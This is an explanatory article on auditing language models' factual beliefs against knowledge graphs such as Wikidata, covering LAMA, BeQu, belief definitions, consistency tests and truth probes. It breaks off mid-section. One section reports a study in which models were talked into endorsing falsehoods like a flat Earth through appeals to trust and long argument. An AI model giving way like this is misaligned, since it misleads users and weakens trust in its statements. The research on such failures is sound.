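# Checking a language model's factual beliefs against knowledge graphs

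## What is compared in an audit

In an audit of a language model's factual beliefs, people systematically draw statements out of the model, compare them with a knowledge graph such as Wikidata, and count how often the two agree. A knowledge graph is a database that holds facts as short, separate statements, for example that Marie Curie's place of birth is Warsaw. A language model is a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it, and it can usually supply Curie's birthplace too. Anyone can look up the fact in the graph, but the model consists of billions of numbers, and no single one stands for Warsaw. People therefore have to question the model to find out what it treats as true.

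People who oversee AI systems have reason to want a model checked against a knowledge graph, because the check gives them a list of explicit statements, each with a verdict, that they can inspect and argue about. But a mismatch can have several causes. The model may hold a false belief, the graph may be out of date, the two entries may concern different things that share a name, or the model may have guessed an answer that would change on a second try. The main question is therefore when disagreement with a graph shows a false belief, and when that is useful for oversight.

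### Triples and knowledge graphs

An audit compares triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). An ordinary sentence usually contains several. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) splits a sentence about Leonard Nimoy, an actor who played Spock in the science-fiction film *Star Trek*, into five triples: Nimoy's profession is actor, he starred in *Star Trek*, he played Spock, Spock is a character in *Star Trek*, and the genre of *Star Trek* is science fiction. The word "graph" refers to the network that triples form when each subject and object is drawn as a point and each relation as a labelled arrow.

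Different things can share a name, so Wikidata gives each one a fixed identifier. It has two entries labelled "Elvis Presley", Q303 for the singer and Q610926 for his album of that title. Relations have identifiers too; place of birth is P19. A triple made of identifiers therefore means the same thing in every language. A language model produces triples made of words, so someone has to work out which Elvis Presley the words refer to before comparing the triples with the graph.

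Bare triples also can't include dates or conditions. Wikidata adds these to a statement as qualifiers, such as the year of a population figure. On 1 January 2025 it had 1,624,567,397 statements, about a fifth of them with qualifiers (*Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, 2026). An auditor who removes the qualifiers to get simple triples may end up with a 2011 population figure that no longer has a year attached.

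The Wikimedia Foundation, which also hosts Wikipedia, launched Wikidata in 2012. Volunteers edit it, and automated programs import entries in bulk from other databases. It is now the largest open knowledge graph, with over 120 million entities according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025). *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) counts 45.5 million scholarly articles and 77.3 million other entities, so if an auditor drew entities at random, more than a third of the questions would be about scholarly articles. Open editing has also left Wikidata's classification somewhat disorganized. For example, *WiCleanData* (2026) reports that in May 2026, "condition" was among the most general classes above "film".

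YAGO, which dates from 2008, aims to be tidier than Wikidata. *YAGO 4.5* (Suchanek, Alam and colleagues, 2023) describes how a small team takes facts about individual things from Wikidata, fits them under a short list of general classes that the team defines by hand, and enforces logical constraints on the result. Wikidata has constraints too, but does not enforce them. The current release, Télécom Paris' *YAGO 4.6*, contains 39 million entities and 167 million facts, roughly a tenth of Wikidata's number of statements. Because the cleaning leaves facts out, more of a model's true statements will have no match in an audit against YAGO than in one against Wikidata.

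DBpedia, which dates from 2007, is the oldest of the three. Its software extracts facts from Wikipedia, mainly from the infoboxes that list key data beside an article. Suchanek and colleagues note that its makers put coverage ahead of correctness, so it is not fully consistent, and that it does not record the period for which a fact holds. Estimates of its size depend heavily on what they include. Ghosh and colleagues list 3.8 million entities and 75 million facts, while a 2021 figure for DBpedia as a whole exceeds 850 million triples.

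### What a model has instead of entries

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. During training, software gives the model passages with a hidden or upcoming word to predict, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more probable. After enough passages about Marie Curie, the model is likely to finish a sentence about her birthplace with "Warsaw". The weights that make "Warsaw" likely also affect the model's grammar and its predictions about many other facts, and training creates no separate entry for Curie's birthplace.

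The audits described here check what a model can state from its weights alone, without searching or reading documents. This is usually called parametric knowledge. A system that searches the web before answering needs a different kind of check, since its mistakes may come from the page it found.

The idea of treating this knowledge as a sort of database goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). ("Knowledge base" is another name for a knowledge graph.) To look up Dante's birthplace in a graph, one queries it with a triple whose object is missing, (Dante, born in, X). Petroni and colleagues gave language models the equivalent sentence with a blank at the end, and proposed that a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly. They used this idea to build a test called LAMA. BERT-large, one of the leading models at the time, did about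 as well on it as a knowledge base that conventional software had extracted from text known to contain the answers. BERT-large also needed no schema, the fixed list of relations that somebody must draw up before filling a graph.

Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) replied in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* that comparing a model with a knowledge graph hides the difference between predicting a fact and looking it up. One can list everything in a graph, or check that a given fact is absent. Neither is possible with a model, because it gives some probability to every possible continuation. Their examples came from GPT-3, then among the largest models. It correctly completed a sentence about Alan Turing's birthplace with "London" at 83% confidence, but for the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun it gave France 67% and Canada 26%. LeCun is a citizen of France and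 the United States, so Canada was wrong, and Wikidata, which listed only France at the time, was incomplete.

Alan Turing never married, and Wikidata states this explicitly by listing "no value" for his spouse. Given the words "Alan Turing married", GPT-3 continued with "Sara Lavington" at a probability of 21%. Razniewski and colleagues saw nothing in a model's weights that could serve as a "no value" entry. They added that a curator can correct a wrong entry in a graph and trace it to a source, but could do neither with GPT-3.

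"Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases" concludes that language models could not broadly replace knowledge bases but could help to curate them. Before adding a new claim to a graph, such as that Leonardo da Vinci won the Turing Award, a curator could check it against a model and reject it if the model gave it little support.

These mistakes come from a model that is long out of date, but it is still hard to list what a model believes. To survey the factual knowledge of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, Ghosh and colleagues used a collection whose makers had to prompt the model about one entity after another, at a cost of over $14,000. The collection contains 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities. It records only the model's responses to one way of asking, and could have missed many statements the model would make if asked differently.

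An auditor uses the knowledge graph to check the model, whereas Razniewski and colleagues wanted to use the model to check the graph. Either way, a mismatch means that something is wrong or missing somewhere, and further work has to establish where.

### One house, from prompt to score

In the BeQu benchmark, models state whatever they can about an entity. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) illustrates this with the Donald L. Conner House, a small flat-roofed home in Midland, Michigan, which the architect Alden B. Dow designed in 1936. The example covers OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All three companies now have newer models.

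An auditor first chooses what to ask about. The auditor can take a set of facts from the graph and turn each into a question, or take a set of entities and accept any statement the model makes about them. BeQu uses the second approach, and the house is one of its entities.

The next step is **eliciting** the statements. The BeQu prompt names the subject and asks for every fact the model has about it, as triples, or an empty list if the subject is unfamiliar. Gemini's list included the house's architect, address, year of construction and listing on the National Register of Historic Places, the official US list of sites worth preserving. Claude produced only five triples, none of which gave the architect, date or address. GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect and gave the location as Norman, Cleveland County, Oklahoma.

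Then the auditor has to **match** each statement to whatever the reference contains on the same point. With Wikidata, this would mean finding the identifiers for the house, the relation "architect" and Goff. Matching was easier for Giordano and Razniewski because their reference for this example was a set of triples that a language model had extracted from the house's Wikipedia article. The remaining steps are the same for either kind of reference.

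Each statement then gets a **verdict**. It is *supported* if the reference confirms it, *contradicted* if the reference conflicts with it, and *undecided* if the reference does not settle the matter. Giordano and Razniewski call these "entailed", "contradictory" and "neutral". In BeQu, a separate language model, the judge, decides the verdict. It marked GPT-5.4's architect and location as contradicted. The house cannot stand in both Michigan and Oklahoma, so the location is wrong if the reference is right. But a house can have two architects, so "Goff" conflicts with "Dow" only if we assume the reference names them all. Two addresses are in circulation for this house, 402 Lingle Lane and 2705 Manor Street, and BeQu's judge is instructed to answer "undecided" if it finds both in its evidence.

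Last, the auditor **aggregates** the verdicts, usually into two figures:

- Precision = supported statements ÷ all statements the model made.
- Recall = reference facts the model stated ÷ all facts in the reference.

Suppose the reference has twenty facts about a building and a model makes five statements, four of them supported, each matching a different fact. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 20%. Leaving facts out, as Claude did with the house, lowers a model's recall but not its precision. Neither measure accounts for how serious an error is, and both can count one error several times. If a model places a house in the wrong town, county and state, and states each as a separate triple, that one error produces three contradicted statements.

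GPT-5.4's answer on the Conner House came from a preliminary run and is not a sound basis for judging the model. In the main experiment on 500 sampled entities, GPT-5.4 had the highest combined score of twenty models, though its lead over two Google models was not statistically significant. Its recall was 26.4%. Of its statements, 67.1% were supported, 28.2% undecided and 4.7% contradicted.

The model's precision is 67%, but the reference contradicts fewer than one in twenty of its statements. Most of the remaining statements are undecided, meaning that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts them. Leaving these out of the calculation raises precision to 93%. Neither figure is the true accuracy, because some undecided statements are presumably false and others are true facts missing from the reference. How to treat them depends on what one takes a missing entry to mean, and the choice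 changes the same model's score by 26 points.

Contradictions also need checking, because the knowledge graph may be wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked test questions drawn from Wikidata against Wikipedia and primary sources, and found that about three quarters of the questions on company headquarters had stale answers. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. For sculptures, Wikidata often listed the foundry that cast the bronze as the "creator", so it attributed Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* to Susse Frères. A model that correctly answered "San Jose" and "Giacometti" would be marked as contradicted both times. These questions concerned relatively obscure entities, and headquarters change over time, so the error rate is weak evidence about Wikidata in general, but it is high enough to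 make an audit that relies on the headquarters relation unreliable.

The reference is right about the Conner House, which is in Midland, and GPT-5.4's statement is false. It is less clear whether one false statement, in reply to one prompt, amounts to a belief that the house is in Oklahoma. That depends on what one requires of a belief.

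## When an answer counts as a belief

In reply to one prompt, GPT-5.4 placed the Conner House in Oklahoma. That is only an output, and the model might answer "Michigan" the next time. If it answered "Oklahoma" in nearly every new conversation, however people worded the question, and also put the house in the Central time zone, it would have a stable disposition to assert the claim. It might also have an internal representation of the claim's truth, a pattern in its calculations that separates statements it treats as true from the rest and affects what it writes. It still wouldn't know that the house is in Oklahoma, because the house is in Michigan and nobody can know something false.

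A language model may give an answer it would not repeat, and may also hold information it never states. An auditor starts from the model's outputs, so they need a definition that specifies which further tests an output must pass to count as a belief.

### Definitions of belief and knowledge

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) takes its definition of belief from the philosophers Newen and Starzak. They define a belief as a state that carries information about how things are, separate from any state that motivates action. Its holder must be able to combine it with other beliefs and with goals, respond to new information, and show some logical consistency. All of these properties come in degrees. Hase and colleagues chose a lenient definition because a strict one would rule out much of what people sincerely say they believe. They also preferred "belief" to "knowledge" because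 philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, and it is harder to show that a model has a justification than that it believes something.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, wrote definitions that are easier to turn into tests. For them a model believes a proposition *p* if it gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as other cities in a statement about a capital. The comparison matters because models give a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. They also define a stronger state, belief+, with three conditions:

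- the model believes *p*;
- for every *q* that follows from *p*, the model believes *q*;
- the model believes no *q* that implies *p* is false.

Every proposition has endless consequences, so nobody meets this standard in full, and an auditor can only test a few of them. Fierro and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model affirmed that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so it failed the third condition. This seems too harsh, because many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't. An auditor who tests implications should choose ones that hold without exception.

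Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each of five definitions of knowledge from philosophy.

| Knowledge is... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| true belief+ | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| true belief with a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state of its own kind, not built out of belief | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
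| true belief reached by aiming only at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that leads to correct predictions on relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

They also asked philosophers and computer scientists whether language models know anything at present. Among the philosophers, 54% answered no and 11% yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% answering no and 34% yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists).

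The two most popular definitions of knowledge both depend on how a belief came about, which a comparison with Wikidata cannot show. A reference graph can help show whether a belief is true. An auditor who reports that a model "knows" 80% of some set of facts is therefore claiming more than matching triples can show. Even calling the model's answers "true beliefs" requires separate evidence that the model believes them.

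### Shanahan's objection

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that no answer from a bare language model, meaning the trained weights without the chat system around them, can be evidence of a belief. A bare model only estimates which words are likely to come next. It is likely to continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" in the same way that it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", which involves no fact about the world. Shanahan therefore argues that knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. The model cannot check its words against anything outside the text, so it cannot treat a sentence as true in the way people do. A whole system built around a model could in principle have beliefs, but a simple question-answering program does not.

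Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Using "believes" as shorthand is also harmless, as when someone says their phone thinks they are in the car park.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth about many things because it helped. A model trained to predict text might likewise track which statements are true because that improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a hypothesis to test and accept that it may be wrong.

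An auditor can also use a weaker standard than Shanahan's. The model only needs a stable disposition to treat a proposition as true, and this disposition must affect what else the model writes in ways that someone who knows about it can predict. Shanahan could accept this as a careful version of the shorthand. But models may not have dispositions that are stable and consequential enough to meet this standard, and two papers from 2026 bear on whether they do.

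The more encouraging one is Smolin and Wilder (2026), *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at certain odds. Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with one number per case, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they read as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j* their formula is

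logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* above zero,

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The constants α and β are fixed for each question, so only *z* can explain why a model treats two patients differently, and a higher *z* can only make "yes" more likely.

They inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weak models did much worse. In the best models, a single request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full estimate, so auditors can mostly just ask for one. However, these were judgments under uncertainty, and the results may not hold for recalled facts such as birthplaces.

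Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several answers after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Part of what looks like a model's belief can therefore be specific to one conversation.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to persuade models of five falsehoods: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. Without offering evidence, they appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a system trained on data it can't check has no right to be certain of anything. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Every model endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgment in at least one conversation. Appeals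 to trust were enough to sway the older models, but some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, gave way only after longer philosophical argument.

Sokol and colleagues recorded whether a model gave in during any of five attempts, but not how often, and they did not try the same script on people. They also describe the method inconsistently, saying in one place that the dialogues run for all 20 turns and in another that they stop as soon as the model gives in, so it is hard to compare how long the models resisted. A model that writes "The Earth is flat" after a long plea for trust may also be playing along. They excluded openly hypothetical answers, but cannot rule out that a model was pretending without saying so.

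These results are compatible. The weights do not change during a conversation, so a model that has conceded that the Earth is flat would presumably say it is round again in a new chat. Its disposition to say the Earth is round is stable when someone asks plainly, but weaker when someone argues for an hour. The reply to Shanahan therefore holds in a narrower form: an auditor can speak of beliefs, but has to specify the conditions under which the model was asked. Short, neutral questions don't reveal what a model will maintain against a persistent user.

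### Testing a belief by asking more questions

The definitions suggest four checks. For the Conner House, an auditor might rephrase the question ("Which state is the house in?"), ask about the opposite ("Is it true that the house is not in Oklahoma?"), ask about something the answer implies ("Which time zone is it in?"), and challenge the answer ("Are you sure? I read that it's in Michigan.").

Hase and colleagues measured agreement under **paraphrase** as the share of pairs of equivalent questions that received the same answer. Agreement was 69.5% on a set of ordinary questions and 25.8% on prompts built from Wikidata. The Wikidata prompts were awkward ("Mary Good has relation 'award received' to"), and many had several right answers, so a model that named a different one of Good's awards each time would count as inconsistent. On the ordinary questions, agreement was 92% when the model's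 original answer was correct and 61% when it was wrong. A wrong answer is therefore less likely than a right one to be a settled belief, which matters because auditors most want to interpret the wrong answers.

One study tested **implied facts** with pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When the model correctly accepted the first statement, it was right about the second 85.6% of the time. The first statement implies the second, so if a viper has no brain, it isn't a vertebrate. But when the model rejected the second statement, it rejected the first only 16.5% of the time. It had apparently learned many separate true statements without learning how they were connected. The models tested had about 100 million parameters, far fewer than any in wide use today, so these figures are out of date, but the tests are still good.

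Language models' failures on negation are also long-standing. Kassner (2025), in *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*, a thesis that collects papers from 2020 to 2023, examined how models handled negated questions, misleading hints, rewordings and different languages. The models held a lot of factual knowledge but often contradicted themselves, which made it hard to tell what they believed. Kassner proposed giving a model a separate memory of its earlier answers, so that it could check new answers against them. An audit of such a system would test the model and its memory together.

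The most systematic experiment on **stability** is in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025). It tested 16 open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were neither. Those that were neither concerned things invented for research, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", or came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Each model first judged the true statements alone, choosing between "true", "false" and "neither", then judged them again after reading 100 of the invented or fictional statements as background.

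After the invented statements, the models stopped accepting 36.3% of all the true statements about cities, 27.1% of those about medicines and 21.4% of those about words. After the fictional statements, they stopped accepting 26.1%, 24.6% and 18.4%, respectively. These percentages understate the effect because they are shares of all the true statements, including those the models had not accepted at first. The models initially accepted only 61% of the true statements about cities, and they stopped accepting about 59% of those after the invented statements.

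Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material changes models' verdicts most. The order of the results supports this, but the fictional statements had much of the same effect. The study did not test 100 ordinary true statements for comparison, so some of the effect may come from putting any long list before the question. The low starting figure also suggests that several of the models had trouble with the multiple-choice format. The results still matter to auditors, because they show that earlier text in a conversation can change a large share of a small model's verdicts.

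### Reading a truth signal from activations

Questioning has a built-in limit, because what a model writes depends on its instructions and on its training to please users as well as on any belief. Researchers have therefore tried to look inside. As a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To build a linear probe, a researcher runs many statements of known truth through the model and saves the activations from one layer, often those at the last word. A simple program then looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score

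*w* · *h* + *b*

is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* · *h* means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. In effect the program finds a direction along which true and false statements separate. The researcher can then score new statements with the same *w* and *b*. The probe never receives the words themselves, only the activations.

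A probe could help when an answer is ambiguous. Sokol and colleagues suggest using one when a model gives in and agrees that the Earth is flat, to see whether anything changes inside the model or only the wording does. A probe requires access to the model's activations, so an outside auditor can't use one on a model available only through a chat window.

The main objection is that a probe may pick up something that merely goes along with truth in its training examples. Those examples have to be well-settled facts, which are also widely believed and easy to verify online, so a probe that detected "most people believe this" would score just as well. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar problem from their earlier work on probes by Azaria and Mitchell, which were trained on statements without negations. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate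 once the set included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", where guessing at random would give 50%.

They propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on facts the model can be expected to have.
- Coherence: the readings respect logic and do not change when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
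- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

A researcher can test for use by altering the activations along the supposed truth direction and checking whether the model's answers change to match. Marks and Tegmark did this with true-or-false questions. They also found that the direction could differ between positive and negated statements about the same cities, which counts against uniformity. A probe can satisfy one criterion and fail the others, so Herrmann and Levinstein want all four met to a reasonable degree.

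Researchers check a probe on statements where they expect the model to be right, but an auditor is mainly looking for false beliefs. If the probe reads "true" on a false statement, the auditor can't tell from that reading alone whether the model believes the statement or the probe is wrong. Only a good record on the other criteria can make the first explanation more likely.

Dies and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for care. They also retrained a probe after relabelling the invented statements as true, without changing the models. For 32.7% of all the true word definitions, the original probe classified them as true and the new one did not. The share for cities was 2.1%. When they relabelled the fictional statements instead, the highest share was 4.1%. Activations for real and invented definitions are apparently so similar that the boundary between them depends heavily on how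 the researcher labels the examples.

### Facts a model recognizes but does not state

If a model can hold information that it never states, a wrong or missing answer is weak evidence that it lacks the fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. They took about 1,700 questions from four Wikidata relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author) and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined how well a model knows a fact by its ability to rank answers:

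*K* = pairs in the right order ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

The ranking can use the model's outputs, either the probability that it would write each answer or the probability that it answers "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also use a probe of the model's internal activations. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine also called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. The question had two correct and four incorrect candidates, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking by the probability of writing each answer ordered three pairs correctly, ranking by the probability of "True" ordered five, and ranking with the probe ordered all eight.

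Across the three models, *K* was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. The share fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

The objection to truth probes applies here too. "Volvo" occurs in the question, so a probe that favoured answers echoing the question would also have got the bus question right. Gekhman and colleagues' probe can't succeed by detecting which questions are easy, though, because it has to rank answers to the same question. They used only one wording per question and tested no large models. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the samples often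 included no correct answer.

The most useful finding for an auditor may be that asking a model to verify an answer, which needs no probe, beat the other outside methods in every setting. If a model gives a wrong answer, the auditor can present the correct answer along with several wrong ones and ask the model whether each is correct. A model that accepts only the correct one has some knowledge of the fact, and "the model believes the wrong answer" would be a poor description of it.

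### What an auditor should record

None of these papers sets a number of consistent answers that turns an output into a belief. The auditor has to choose one before seeing the results, and keep enough detail for someone else to apply a different one. At a minimum the record should include:

- the exact version of the model, its settings, and whether it could search;
- the full text of each prompt, with any instructions and earlier conversation;
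- every answer from several fresh conversations, including refusals, and not only the most common answer;
- the results for several wordings chosen in advance, since someone who keeps rewording a question until the expected answer appears is no longer testing the model's belief;
- the answers to the negated question and to at least one question whose answer follows without exception;
- whether anyone pushed back, how, and what the model then answered;
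- for a wrong answer, whether the model accepts the correct one when it sees it;
- for a probe, its training statements, the layer it reads, and its accuracy on negations and on subjects outside its training.

Whether an answer matches the reference graph belongs in a separate column, so that a mistake in Wikidata doesn't alter the evidence about what the model believes. A record of the model's answers can't show where a belief came from, because ordinary training text and a deliberately planted false fact could both lead to the same answers.

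## Asking about facts chosen in advance

In targeted probing, an auditor picks a triple from the reference graph, hides its object and asks the model to supply it. Scoring is easy because the auditor already has the expected answer and can put the same questions to any number of models. However, the method covers only what its designers thought to ask, a limitation known as availability bias. The score can also be too low if a badly worded question keeps the model from giving a fact it holds, or too high if the model correctly guesses an answer it doesn't know.

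### The LAMA test

Most later tests descend from LAMA, the 2019 test by Petroni and colleagues. One of its triples is (Adolphe Adam, place of death, Paris), about a French composer. The test turns it into a score in four steps:

1. A person writes one sentence for the whole relation, "X died in Y".
2. Software inserts the subject and leaves a gap for the object: "Adolphe Adam died in ___."
3. The model gives every word in a fixed list of about 21,000 a probability of filling the gap.
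4. The model gets the point if the recorded object comes first.

BERT-large ranked Paris first here, with London a distant second. A relation's score is the share of its facts that the model gets right, and the overall score is the average across relations.

The facts came from four sources. The largest set, T-REx, has 34,039 Wikidata triples covering 41 relations, and software had matched each triple to a passage in Wikipedia. Google-RE has 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. ConceptNet supplied 11,458 commonsense facts, such as that ravens can fly. Petroni and colleagues also rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

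Petroni and colleagues required every answer to be a single token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. They did this because generating longer answers involves extra settings that would have obscured what they were measuring. The rule excluded most people, companies and works of art as answers. It also meant that small differences in wording or spelling counted as errors. When asked what an English bulldog is a subclass of, BERT-large ranked "dogs" above the recorded answer, "dog", and it gave the Australian politician Gordon Scholes's party as "Labour" when the reference had "Labor".

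BERT-large's top prediction was correct for 32.3% of T-REx, 19.2% of ConceptNet, 17.4% of the SQuAD questions and 10.5% of Google-RE. On T-REx, the correct word was among its top ten predictions about 60% of the time. These figures are out of date, since BERT-large had only 340 million parameters, but the problems in interpreting them still arise today.

### Facts that the wording hides

Petroni and colleagues noticed that using a different sentence to query the same relation sometimes gave better results, so they called their score a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge.

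Researchers soon raised the models' scores without changing the models themselves. LPAQA (Jiang et al., 2020) automatically collected up to 40 phrasings of each relation and combined the answers. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) did slightly better by putting ten solved examples before the question, which raised BERT-large's score on T-REx from 32.5% to 44.8%. An example can clarify an ambiguous question. "Neuer plays for ___" could ask for the goalkeeper's club or his country, and putting "Ronaldo plays for Portugal" first makes clear that it means the country.

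Examples helped most with the religion relation because LAMA's wording didn't match its recorded answers. The sentence "X is affiliated with the ___ religion" calls for an adjective such as "Islamic", but the recorded answers were nouns such as "Islam", so a model that knew every answer and used correct grammar would have scored badly.

Some of the answers that examples bring out may not reflect knowledge. BERT-large first completed "Rodmarton is a" with "farmer". Rodmarton is an English village, and when the prompt began with "Nantmor is a village", the model answered "village" with 75.5% probability. That prompt already contains the answer, though Adolphs and colleagues take BERT's answers after examples as proof that it knew what kind of thing Rodmarton is. After an unrelated example about an airport, "town" came first at 16.9% and "village" second at 14.7%, which is about what one might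 guess from the sound of the name.

### Credit for guessing

Suppose a test asks for the native language of 100 people, of whom 60 speak French, 20 English, 10 German and 10 Spanish. One program answers "French" every time, while a second has some information about who the people are.

| Recorded answer | People | Right, always "French" | Right, second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60 | 60 | 40 |
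| English | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| German | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Spanish | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Share of all people | | 60% | 62% |
| Average over the four languages | | 25% | 57% |

The ordinary score hardly separates a model that knows the facts from one that always says "French". Averaging the scores for each language does separate them, because each language then counts equally and always saying "French" scores no better than picking a language at random.

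LAMA had this problem from the start, as Petroni and colleagues' own figures show. They calculated the score a program would get by always answering with the most common object for each relation in the test data.

| Facts | Always the commonest object | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one relations (such as "capital of") | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| T-REx, many subjects sharing one object | 23.9% | 34.2% |
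| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| T-REx overall | 22.0% | 32.3% |

BERT-large clearly had some relevant information about one-to-one relations, but that result covers only two relations and 937 facts. On the 13,096 many-to-many facts, it scored about two points higher than blindly repeating an answer would. It may have got different questions right, so this does not prove that it was repeating itself, but the score alone gives little reason to credit it with knowledge.

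This comparison doesn't detect subtler guessing. BERT tends to predict that people with Italian-sounding names are Italian, and Adolphs and colleagues suspect that it got some birthplaces right from the name alone. They suggest that such guesses are easier to disrupt, noting that giving BERT examples lowered its Google-RE score from 10.5% to about 7%.

Optimized prompts made the problem worse. AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues, 2020) searches for the words that make a model answer a set of training facts correctly, even if those words are gibberish to a person. It raised the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT-large, from 31% to 43% on T-REx. But a search that rewards correct answers also rewards prompts that push the model towards common answers, and such prompts carry information about the test that was not in the model.

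Two papers from 2021 tested this suspicion. Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI for *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, a set of Wikidata facts in which every object of a relation occurs equally often. Models scored lower on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA. The distribution of their answers stayed much the same, although the distribution of correct answers was quite different. The sentence apparently made models favour certain objects whatever the subject was. Cao and colleagues also found that solved examples help mainly by showing what type of thing the answer should be, which fits the Rodmarton case.

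Zhong, Friedman and Chen optimized prompts for a model with random weights. This model contained no facts but still answered some questions correctly, so the prompts must have picked up regularities in the facts used to optimize them. They then set aside the questions that controls of this kind could answer. Optimized prompts had improved accuracy most on those questions, but they also improved it somewhat on the harder ones that remained. The prompts had therefore both uncovered facts in the model and supplied answers themselves.

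A simple correction for guessing subtracts the expected luck. If a model's accuracy is *acc* and guessing would score *c*, the share of facts it knows is

*k* = (*acc* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

*CLADE* (2026) applies this to a small model that had to pick which of five diseases was linked to a drug. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not mention, the model was right 25.1% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, so it knew about 6.4% of them. The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at rate *c*. That is reasonable with five options drawn at random, but can mislead elsewhere. In the native-language example, setting *c* to 60% would imply that the second program knew 5% of the facts, though it got half of the German and Spanish speakers right.

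### Repairs to the method

**KAMEL** (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) drops the single-token rule, so answers to its Wikidata questions can be any length, and some questions have several answers. It leaves out questions whose wording reveals the answer, such as which star the planet Kepler-88c orbits (Kepler-88). It scores answers by precision and recall, so a model that names only three of the four football teams Lionel Messi has played for still gets partial credit.

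**KaRR**, from *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023), deals with both wording and guessing. It combines a model's probabilities over many names and phrasings, then asks how much the subject and the relation each raise the probability of the object. For subject *s*, relation *r* and object *o*,

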